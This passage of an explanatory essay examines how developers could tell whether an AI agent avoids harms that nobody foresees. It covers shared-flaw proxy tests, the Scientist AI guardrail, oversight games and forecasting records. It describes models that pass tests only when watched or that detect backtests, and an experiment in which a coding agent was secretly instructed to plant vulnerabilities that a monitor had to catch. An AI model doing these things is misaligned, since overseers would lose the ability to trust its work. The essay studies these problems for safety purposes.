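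In this example, the developer's choice of definition makes little difference, and the choice of default matters much more. Suppose the default is to install no inhibitor, and the corroding pipes would then have a 50% probability of doing serious harm. The counterfactual harm of B is now between 0 and 20%, and the probability that B prevents a serious harm is between 30% and 50%. An agent that avoids counterfactual harm could therefore accept or reject B, depending on the default.

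Both definitions need probabilities from someone's model of the world. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is grounded and that the training data record whether each action turned out well, so an observer can use the recorded frequencies as the agent's beliefs. For an unforeseeable harm, the observer has only the reviewers' probability of 1% for B, and would conclude that the agent sees little or no harm in B. Developers can use the definitions to specify what they want an agent to avoid, but not to find out what it foresees.

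### Proxy tests with a shared flaw

Developers can still run proxy tests, in which they measure one thing as evidence about another that they cannot measure. Bowkis and colleagues argue that all evidence about the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI will be of this kind, because nobody can safely give it the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers instead use honesty tests, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of internal activity. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the AI.

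Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Later experiments exposed that mistake and physics recovered, but developers of a dangerous AI might not get the same chance, since they could discover their mistake only after putting the AI to use. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with AIs that secretly pursue hidden goals, but developers who test for harm aversion have the same difficulty, because no later experiment will correct their judgement if a harm is never discovered.

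People can interpret every test correctly and still combine the results wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI has no hidden goals. The case looks strong if the papers are independent. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong.

Suppose, for example, that developers think a model is equally likely to be harm-avoiding or careless, where a careless model ignores harm altogether. They run four tests. A harm-avoiding model passes every test, and a careless one has a one-in-three chance of passing each. A pass is therefore three times as likely if the model is harm-avoiding, and this number is the likelihood ratio of a pass. The developers update their odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of each result.

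If the tests are independent, four passes multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. But if the tests share a flaw, such as an obvious cue about which answer the testers want, and a careless model that passes one will therefore pass them all, the other three tests provide no further evidence.

| How the four tests are related | Odds that the model is harm-avoiding | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81 to 1 | 99% |
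| 10% chance that all four share one flaw | 22.5 to 1 | 96% |
| All four certainly share one flaw | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, since testers rarely know whether their tests share a flaw. With a 10% chance of a shared flaw, the odds never rise above 30 to 1, however many tests of this kind the model passes, because a careless model still has one chance in thirty of passing them all.

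Comparing the tests two at a time may not reveal that they are dependent. Suppose a careless model passes each of three tests half the time and any given pair a quarter of the time, as it would if the tests were independent. It could still pass the third test whenever it passes the other two. It would then pass all three a quarter of the time instead of an eighth, and three passes would be evidence against carelessness of only 4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1.

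Bowkis and colleagues expect such connections to be common. Human reviewers share biases, and researchers borrow each other's methods and assumptions. If AI agents do the research, copies of the same model may make the same mistakes. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) found one such shared gap in existing tests. None of the 16 benchmarks they examined scored whether a model's answers help users check them. A model could do well on all 16 and still give the city's engineers no way to see why it prefers one inhibitor.

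Developers could base their conclusion on a few important tests, which would leave fewer connections to work out, but they would then depend on whoever picked the tests. Bowkis and colleagues also mention Bayesian belief networks, which safety-case writers have proposed for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Such a network helps with the connections its builders know about.

### When both policies pass

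The calculation compared a harm-avoiding model with a careless one. A disapproval-avoiding model is harder to distinguish from a harm-avoiding one. On harms that people recognize, the two make the same choices, so they are equally likely to pass a test and the likelihood ratio is 1. Passing four such tests therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged, whether or not the tests are independent.

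Such tests can still make a model look safer overall. If developers initially assign a probability of one third to each of the three kinds of model, and the model passes four independent tests, the probability that it is careless falls to 0.6% and the probability that it is harm-avoiding rises from 33% to almost 50%. Passing more tests can never raise the probability that it is harm-avoiding above 50%, because the probability that it is disapproval-avoiding rises equally.

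*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if two hypotheses about a model predict the same results for everything a set of tests can observe, those tests cannot distinguish them, even if the hypotheses predict very different behaviour elsewhere. In one illustration, agents cross a grid with patches of lava and a bridge. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. Three agents do well in the tests. One avoids lava everywhere, one can find the safe route only by following guardrails, and one takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce.

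Santos-Grueiro also proves that a model's behaviour can differ between testing and real use only as far as the model has information about which one it is in. This is a good reason to make tests realistic, especially if a model might behave well only when it thinks somebody is testing it. But realism does not help with inhibitor B, because a disapproval-avoiding agent would choose B in tests and in real use, whether or not it could tell them apart, and the reviewers would approve both times.

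### Simplicity and knowledge of training

If the tests leave the odds unchanged, the conclusion depends entirely on the odds before testing. People often have good grounds for conclusions that go beyond their tests. For example, engineers trust a calculator that nobody has tried on every pair of numbers, because they know how it works. Developers might likewise know enough about training to say which policy it tends to produce. Santos-Grueiro's theorem allows for this, since it does not apply if something other than the tests determines how the model behaves elsewhere. One candidate is the inductive bias of the training procedure, which is its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

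Training may prefer simple solutions. A standard way to model this is to halve a policy's starting probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the disapproval-avoiding policy took ten more bits to describe than the harm-avoiding one, the odds would start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the harm-avoiding policy. The disapproval-avoiding policy might well be more complicated, because the agent already forecasts what its actions will do and would also have to forecast what people will think of them.

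However, a model that has learned from human writing may already be good at predicting what people think, so using those predictions could take very little extra description. The harm-avoiding policy, by contrast, has to specify which of the many predicted consequences count as harm. Nobody has measured either policy in bits, and the counterexamples to ELK proposals show that the honest solution is not always the shorter one. The simplicity argument could be right, but we cannot yet get a trustworthy number from it.

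Mistakes in the training labels can also outweigh a preference for simplicity. This example treats training, very roughly, as a search for the most probable explanation of the labels, and assumes that 1% of labels are random errors. If the policy behind the labels is disapproval-avoiding, a label that matches human judgment but is wrong about harm had a 99% chance of appearing. If the policy is harm-avoiding, the label must be a random error, which had a 1% chance. The label therefore favours the disapproval-avoiding policy by 99 to 1. Two such independent labels favour it by 9,801 to 1, which more than cancels the 1,024 to 1 from simplicity. Developers who rely on simplicity would have to keep such labels out of the training data, but they cannot recognize them.

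Evidence about how training generalises seems more promising than an argument from simplicity alone. Nobody can directly measure whether good behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers might understand generalisation well enough to predict it. They suggest studying it with tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot. The non-expert supervises the model, and the expert's answers show what the model learned from that supervision.

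Experimenters could train 100 models on labels from people who do not know about certain harms, then count how many avoid those harms anyway. If 90 do, developers could start with odds of 9 to 1 that the next model trained the same way will too. The count would be weaker evidence if all 100 models came from the same data and base model, just as four tests that share a flaw can provide no more evidence than one.

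These would all be harms that some person can foresee, so the developers would have to assume that training works the same way for harms that nobody can foresee. They could partly check this by having people with different levels of knowledge write the labels. If about 90 models avoid the hidden harms whether novices or specialists wrote the labels, the assumption becomes more plausible. If the number falls as the hidden harms get harder for people to foresee, the developers should expect an even lower number for harms that nobody can foresee.

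## Theory: decision rules that use a model's own estimate of harm

Developers who cannot tell whether an agent is averse to harm could try a safeguard that does not depend on its aversion. A predictor estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, and ordinary code blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. For inhibitor B, the predictor's estimate would be 20%, and the code would block the order even if no model was averse to harming the residents.

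The code then makes the choice depend on the estimate, and anyone can read the code to see why. The remaining question is whether the estimate is honest, meaning that it matches what the predictor's evidence supports, and calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the scientific director of the Montreal non-profit LawZero, told 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

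### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the predictor at the center of LawZero's Scientist AI design. The predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. This probability should approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from starting assumptions (the prior) and a fixed body of data.

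Ordinary language models learn to continue text, so they learn what people would say. To avoid this, the developers of a Scientist AI would first sort every record into facts and claims. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts. Almost everything else is stored as a claim that somebody made, with its source and date. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward. Whether the Earth does so is a separate, hidden variable that the predictor has to estimate.

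In the water case, the predictor could be certain that a reviewer called B harmless and still give only an 80% probability that B is harmless. Developers would ask for the probability that B is harmless, in an attempt to get a direct translator without relying on people's labels. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because one fact about a chemical can explain many measurements and claims about it, so a model that explains the data well should learn the fact.

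This argument is weaker for unforeseeable harms. Nobody has claimed that B is harmful, and no measurement shows it, so the predictor has to infer the harm from mechanisms it learned elsewhere. The developers would have little evidence that it interprets "B will harm residents" as they do rather than as "experts will conclude that B harmed residents". Bengio and colleagues assume that meanings carry over to such statements and want developers to test the assumption. They acknowledge that their design only partly solves ELK, since a network might encode information that it cannot express in words.

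According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. In a guardrail, withholding knowledge can be as harmful as lying, because a 1% estimate of harm looks the same whether the predictor has good evidence that B is safe or has failed to use evidence that B is unsafe.

### Training that ignores consequences

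A predictor can sometimes improve its accuracy by changing events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. To remove this incentive, Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the process may reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause when used. The data also stay fixed during a training run, so if developers later observe the effects of an answer, they may add them only to the data for a new run.

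The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of actions, including its own answers, but training does not reward it for causing those effects or give it a reason to avoid harm. LawZero describes it as neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not a saint either. A tester should therefore find no harm aversion in the predictor.

The formal definition of consequence-invariant training uses relabelled futures, such as one in which heads and tails are swapped in every future coin toss. This relabelling leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, and the training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry, but they concede that it is difficult to confirm from a system's outward behaviour that its training has it too.

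### The guardrail applied to inhibitor B

The guardrail compares the probability of a harm *H* if the system releases an answer with its probability if the system stays silent. It measures the increase in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

excess = max(0, log-odds of *H* if released − log-odds of *H* if withheld).

The system withholds the answer if the excess reaches a threshold α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system gives no prediction.

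To apply the test to actions, developers need a default action to compare with. If they set α at 0.69, the guardrail blocks any action that at least doubles the odds of serious harm.

| Default | Whose estimates | Harm with default | Harm with B | Excess | Decision on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibitor A | Predictor's | 1% | 20% | 3.21 | Block |
| Inhibitor A | Reviewers' | 1% | 1% | 0 | Allow |
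| No inhibitor | Predictor's | 50% | 20% | 0 | Allow |

With A as the default, the guardrail would block B even if the predictor's estimate for B were as low as 2%. The estimate does not have to be very accurate, but it has to differ from the reviewers'. As with counterfactual harm, the result depends on the default, and B passes if the default is no inhibitor. Bengio and colleagues say that their test assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that other cases need a separate analysis of the threshold.

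Log-odds measure relative increases in risk, so the same guardrail would block an action that raised the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 but allow one that raised it from 40% to 50%. It would also allow an action that raised the log-odds by 0.5, but ten such increases in a row would take a 1% risk to 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, but leave open how to divide it among individual decisions.

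The developers also have to define *H*. They can do so in ordinary language, and the predictor can allow for several interpretations. But if their definition of serious harm leaves out the loss of a fraction of an IQ point, the guardrail will ignore that loss even if the predictor predicts it perfectly.

### What the safety bound covers

Training might produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of *H*, over the whole deployment, by more than the chosen limit. They group all possible predictors by how badly they fit the training target. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply the share in a group. They prove that

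probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is harder, because nobody can compute either directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. For a chatbot to damage the mental health of 100 users, a guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They argue that *C* is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Researchers could refute a claim about *R* by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

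Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. It does not apply to the water case, where one wrong number is enough to cause the harm. A predictor can report 1% for B instead of 20% without coordinating that answer with its others.

They also measure danger by the posterior, which reflects what the data support and may differ from the truth. Suppose B really has a 20% chance of causing serious harm.

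| Risk that the data support | Predictor's report | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | The guardrail blocks B |
| 20% | 1% | The city installs B because the predictor misreports the evidence |
| 1% | 1% | The city installs B although the predictor is honest |

Errors like the one in the middle row should become rare with enough training, if the predictor converges on the posterior as Bengio and colleagues assume. But this holds on average over many questions, and B could be an exception. The bound does not cover the last row, because it excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognize a hazard.

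The reviewers cannot tell the last two rows apart, because both show the 1% estimate they expected. To find the misreport, they would have to calculate the posterior themselves, but an exact calculation takes far too much computation even for the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the predictor with partly independent controls, but a second control would help only if it also foresaw the harm.

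More data of the right kind could help with the honest mistake. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system cannot learn causes from data without causal assumptions or actions of its own. This objection is too strong, because the data can include experiments that other people have run. But such data would help with an unforeseeable harm only if someone happened to have run experiments relevant to it.

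Nobody can yet test how well the design works in practice. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting of claims and facts must achieve, but they don't give an algorithm for it. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the honest AI as still being built.

### Using the most cautious plausible theory

A single probability can hide a disagreement between theories. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to a theory of pipe chemistry under which B has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and 10% to a theory under which that chance is 20%. The weighted average is 2.9%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow B. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the highest estimate from any plausible theory instead, which here would be 20%.

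One decision rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction *k* of the total for itself and all the theories above it. If *k* is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list. When it does, the highest risk estimate from any theory on the list is at least as high as the true risk.

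The guardrail has to be very cautious to be reliable. If the true theory started with a probability of 0.1%, *k* would have to be below 1 in 20,000 for the guardrail to be right 95% of the time. It would then have to take account of very unlikely theories, some of which will wrongly predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tried the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that exploded if it paid out too much. With a very small *k*, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. Explosions were frequent when *k* was close to 1.

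This rule can account for a theory that no human has thought of, as long as the predictor includes it. The guarantee does not apply if the predictor gave the true theory zero prior probability, and overseers who had not thought of the theory themselves would not notice that it was missing.

A predictor trained on good data may still learn to predict the wrong thing. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when somebody records harm. Both predict the same data as long as the records are right, so the data cannot favour the first. When a harm goes unrecorded, the evidence shifts towards the second. If B lowered children's IQ and nobody ever found out, each record showing no harm would make the predictor more likely to learn what gets recorded instead of what happens, and its low estimates of harm from B would match the records very well.

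### Warnings that people do not act on

A guardrail could also refer a doubtful action to a person instead of blocking it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how this can fail even when the person and the AI have the same goal. In the main example, a warehouse robot plans to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator cannot see. The robot, however, does not know how much the operator values safety over speed, which she does know. It can go ahead or ask her, but it cannot cancel the plan on its own.

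The plan is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let the robot proceed. She would stop it only if she thought the chance was above 34%. The robot can predict that she would not stop it, and asking her would reduce the payoff by 100, so it proceeds without asking and the stack falls.

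Tong calls the set of such cases a slab of avoidable harm. The robot knows that the action is harmful, and stopping it would be justified, but the operator relies on her prior belief. They can fix this by agreeing beforehand that the robot will ask only when it has found a hazard. If the robot asks, the operator then knows that the shelf is unsafe, and she stops the plan whatever she believed before. This is worthwhile if the robot thinks there is more than a 12% chance that she has preferences that would make her want to stop.

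The panel in the water case could make the operator's mistake. Choosing B saves $2 million if the agent knows of no special hazard, and loses $17 million on average if the agent is right about the 20%. Without a credible warning, the panel should reject B only if it thinks there is more than a 10.5% chance that the agent has found such a hazard. A panel that initially puts that chance at 1% would therefore approve B.

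Tong assumes the robot is right about the shelf, but a panel deciding whether to believe the agent needs to know how reliable its warnings are. If the panel starts with a 1% probability that an inhibitor is hazardous, a warning should change its decision only if the agent is at least about 12 times as likely to warn about a hazardous inhibitor as about a harmless one. Nobody can measure that ratio for hazards that people cannot identify.

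The panel could learn from outcomes instead. Tong gives bounds on how many outcomes an overseer must see, on average, before her belief crosses the threshold. If visible harm appears in 20% of cities that use a hazardous inhibitor and 1% of cities that use a harmless one, the panel would need to observe an average of between about 6 and 13 cities, each using B for ten years. The panel will never learn whether B is hazardous if the harm never shows up in anything it observes.

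### Adjusting caution after observed losses

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* relies on outcomes to set the level of caution itself. Several weak overseers score each action the agent proposes, and also score a safe default. The penalty Δ for an action is the sum of the absolute differences between its scores and the default's. If *U* is the agent's own score for the action, the system picks the action with the highest

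*U* − λΔ,

where λ is the level of caution. After each action, somebody observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the system adds η(ℓ − *r*) to λ, where *r* is the target rate of losses and η sets the size of the steps.

With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, a full loss raises λ by 0.285, and an action without loss lowers it by 0.015. One full loss therefore offsets 19 actions without loss, which pulls the average loss towards 5%. By the theorem, the average loss over *n* actions is at most *r* + *K*/*n*, where *K* depends on η and on how far λ must rise before the system always chooses the default. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

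In one experiment, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The experimenters scored each patch with ten calls to a weaker model. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0% of the problems but accepted a vulnerability in 55.0%. A controller with a target of 5% accepted vulnerabilities in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems, not much more than the 12.0% solved by always choosing the minimal patch. The controller could correct itself because the experimenters had arranged the vulnerabilities and knew which patches contained them.

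The guarantee covers only observed losses. It also assumes that the default causes no loss and that every other action has a positive penalty. Suppose inhibitor A is the default. The reviewers see no difference in safety between A and B, so if they score only safety, Δ is zero for B. Because B is cheaper, the system then chooses it at any level of caution. If B does harm that nobody detects, the system records no loss and lowers λ, so it becomes less cautious with other actions too.

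Losses that people discover late weaken the bound. If feedback arrives up to *D* decisions late, the bound on the average loss over *n* decisions rises by *D*/*n*. For a system that makes one decision a day and learns each result ten years later, the bound is 100 percentage points higher after the first ten years, which makes it useless, and still 10 points higher after a century. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* says that the method is not as well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

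The developers could add the agent's own estimate of harm to the overseers' scores, since the method accepts any number as a score. B's penalty would then be 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. With *U* in millions of dollars, the system would choose A for any λ above about 10.5. But if the agent wrongly estimated 1% for B, the penalty would be zero again, and a harm that nobody detected would never raise λ.

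## Forecasting records: predictions checked against later events

A guardrail needs an accurate estimate of harm, and reviewers cannot check the estimate when the model gives it. For some estimates, people only have to wait. If a model says in June that a dam has a 20% chance of failing by December, everyone will know in December whether it failed. The outcome is a label that no reviewer could have written in June, and the model cannot improve its score by telling reviewers what they already believe. (Training on simulated hindsight supplies no such label, because a simulated outcome is another forecast.)

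One outcome is weak evidence about a forecast, but a long record shows whether a model is calibrated. Researchers often summarise a record with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes.

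A good forecasting record would be evidence that the water agent predicts harm, but not that it acts on its predictions. The record can include only harms that happen and that somebody notices. For other harms, researchers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another, which doesn't require knowing the outcome.

### Parity with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench is a public benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least as large as the one observed,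 in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

Half of ForecastBench's questions apply templates to data series, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on these by May 2026. The other half come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on events. The Forecasting Research Institute considers these a better test in some ways, because they often call for judgement about events without a close precedent. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on them, which no AI had done before, but the margins of error overlap so much that the institute interprets the result as a tie.

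Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores on ForecastBench are old. The superforecasters answered the questions once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and rarely updating their answers, whereas they normally forecast in teams that argue and revise. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the complaint is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its statistical adjustment for the time gap is becoming less reliable, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

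Good Judgment also doubts that market questions require much judgement. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a forecaster can largely work out from sports databases. A more serious problem is that forecasters can see the market price, which is the probability that the platform's users have already settled on. When GPT-4.5 was given these prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994.

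In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the price that forecasters could see. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. ForecastBench also runs some models without the tools that the leading systems use, both with and without showing them the price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better, these models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

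Copying market prices matters more for unforeseeable harms than for football. If a market existed on whether inhibitor B is harmful, its price would be about 1%, because people see no danger. A system that gets its accuracy from prices would also forecast 1%, however good its record.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids stale comparisons by having ten professional forecasters compete with bots on new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals and a team of the ten best bots were practically level, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in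 another contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, in late August.

The best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. For example, the 297 scored questions in Metaculus's spring tournament concerned events between January and May. These results are limited evidence about how well AI systems would predict a harm that takes ten years to develop, and a system that only matches people may fail to foresee the same harms they do.

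A forecasting record in familiar fields may also be a poor guide to accuracy in unfamiliar ones. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. That miss alone proves little, because unlikely events sometimes happen, but underestimating progress every year is harder to attribute to bad luck. A harm that no person can foresee probably has no close precedent either, so forecasts of it could go wrong in a similar way.

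### Hurricane tracks

In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind model predicted storms' paths more accurately, on average, than the official forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center. The center's forecasters have consulted AI models since June of that year.

A more accurate forecast of a storm's path can change which towns evacuate. People can check the model's prediction against the storm's actual location five days later without understanding how the model produced the forecast. They can therefore verify within days that a model predicted a harm better than humans did, even when the best human forecasters, with AI models to consult, predicted something else.

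Hurricanes are an unusually easy case, though. Everybody agrees that they are harmful and knows what to measure, and each storm tests many forecasts. The storm also takes the same path whatever the model predicts. The model makes no choices, so its record doesn't show whether it would avoid causing harm if it could.

### Predicting what an action would change

The water agent has to predict what would happen if the city installed B. This is a conditional forecast, which people can check only if the city does install B. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the questions. In November 2026, the experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters.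 The institute was preparing a new benchmark to measure the gap.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show whether a city's choice of inhibitor causes harm. Suppose half of all cities have old pipes, and the chance of serious harm is 10% in those cities and 1% in the rest, whichever inhibitor they use. Cities with old pipes are short of money, so 80% of them buy the cheaper B, while only 20% of the others do. Serious harm will then follow in 8.2% of the cities that use B and 2.8% of those that use A. A forecaster who gives these figures has answered both conditional questions correctly, but B caused none of the harm. An agent that mistook the difference for an effect of B would pay more for A and prevent nothing. If the cities that buy B have better pipes instead, the same mistake can hide harm that B does cause.

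The city needs a causal forecast, meaning a forecast of the difference the choice itself makes. Alexander describes how to build one from many conditional forecasts. The forecaster lists the other factors that could affect the outcome and makes a separate forecast for every combination. In the example, separate forecasts for old and new pipes would reveal that B makes no difference. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which would be absurd to ask of a person but is little work for an AI. At least one company already tries something like this, though no study shows how well it works. The forecaster still has to list the right factors, and when a harm is unforeseeable, people cannot tell whether the list is complete.

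Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test causal forecasts. An experimenter can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times from the same point. The replays show what happens with and without the decision, so researchers can observe the harm it avoided, which they can't do in a real city. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but an AI that is good at ordinary questions and bad at causal ones in Freeciv may well have the same weakness elsewhere.

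### How many outcomes a rare harm requires

Serious harms are usually rare, so it takes many outcomes to tell a good forecaster of harm from a bad one. Suppose the true chance of harm is 1% on every question, and that one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 3%. When no harm follows, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009, so the first forecaster is ahead by 0.0008. When harm does follow, the scores are 0.9801 and 0.9409, and the second is ahead by 0.0392. On average, the first forecaster leads by

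0.99 × 0.0008 − 0.01 × 0.0392 = 0.0004.

The lead varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 0.004, ten times its average. Over *n* questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.004/√*n*. The average lead reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, after about 400 questions.

If a harm has a 1% chance of occurring on each question, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 3%, 400 questions will include about four harms on average. The 1% forecaster scores better if there are fewer than eight, which has a probability of 95%. With 100 questions, the probability that the 1% forecaster scores better is only 74%. Rarer harms require more questions. If the true chance is *p* and the worse forecaster says 3*p*, the testers need about 4/*p* questions to reach 95%, so a harm with a chance of 1 in 10,000 requires about 40,000.

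Few records are this long. The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench's market questions rests on 57 resolved questions about all kinds of subjects. The questions must also be independent. If a single unknown fact about B's chemistry decides whether it harms anyone, then 400 cities that use B are much closer to one test than to 400. Large disagreements take fewer outcomes to settle, which is why 14 or 15 unharmed cities were enough to count heavily against an estimate of 20%. Games also help, because a computer can replay them hundreds of times. Showing that a move raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 3% would take about 400 replays with the move and 400 without it.

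A good overall score does not show that a forecaster is good at predicting rare harms. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does moderately well on the coin tosses averages about 0.10. A developer who chose a guardrail by average score would pick the second forecaster, although the first would be better at guarding against rare harms.

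Calibration can mislead in the same way. In another of their examples, a forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because exactly one cardinal wins, but they don't indicate which one. Likewise, if one inhibitor in a hundred is dangerous, a model that assigns each one a 1% chance of being dangerous is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning of the dangerous one.

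### Backtests and hindsight

Waiting to see whether predictions come true is slow, so researchers often run a backtest instead. They limit a forecaster to what people knew at some past date and ask about events that have happened since. A backtest could cover decades of events in an afternoon, including harms that took a generation to appear. The difficulty is making sure the forecaster doesn't use knowledge from after that date.

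A modern model has usually read about the outcome, so researchers ask only about events after the end of its training data. The date that a developer gives for this is not reliable, however. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When they told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the date and place. (It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October.)

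Search engines can also introduce hindsight. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous after the Covid-19 pandemic began. Even if the pages were old, the search engine ranked them using later information. In a backtest about chemical safety, a search limited to old pages could put an obscure early study at the top because later events made it important.

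A backtest question can reveal its answer. If somebody in 2025 backtests a forecaster on whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. Questions about harm have a similar problem, because people rarely ask whether an old product turned out to be dangerous unless it did. A model that detects it is being backtested can therefore score well by answering yes.

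Luck is a further problem when many forecasters compete. Before the 2024 US election, a forecaster could have assumed that one candidate would win and based every prediction for 2025 on that assumption. With even odds, this gamble had a 50% chance of producing an outstanding record. Developers who pick the best of several hundred forecasters may pick one that made a bold assumption and happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, because a gamble is unlikely to succeed every time.

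### Models trained only on old text

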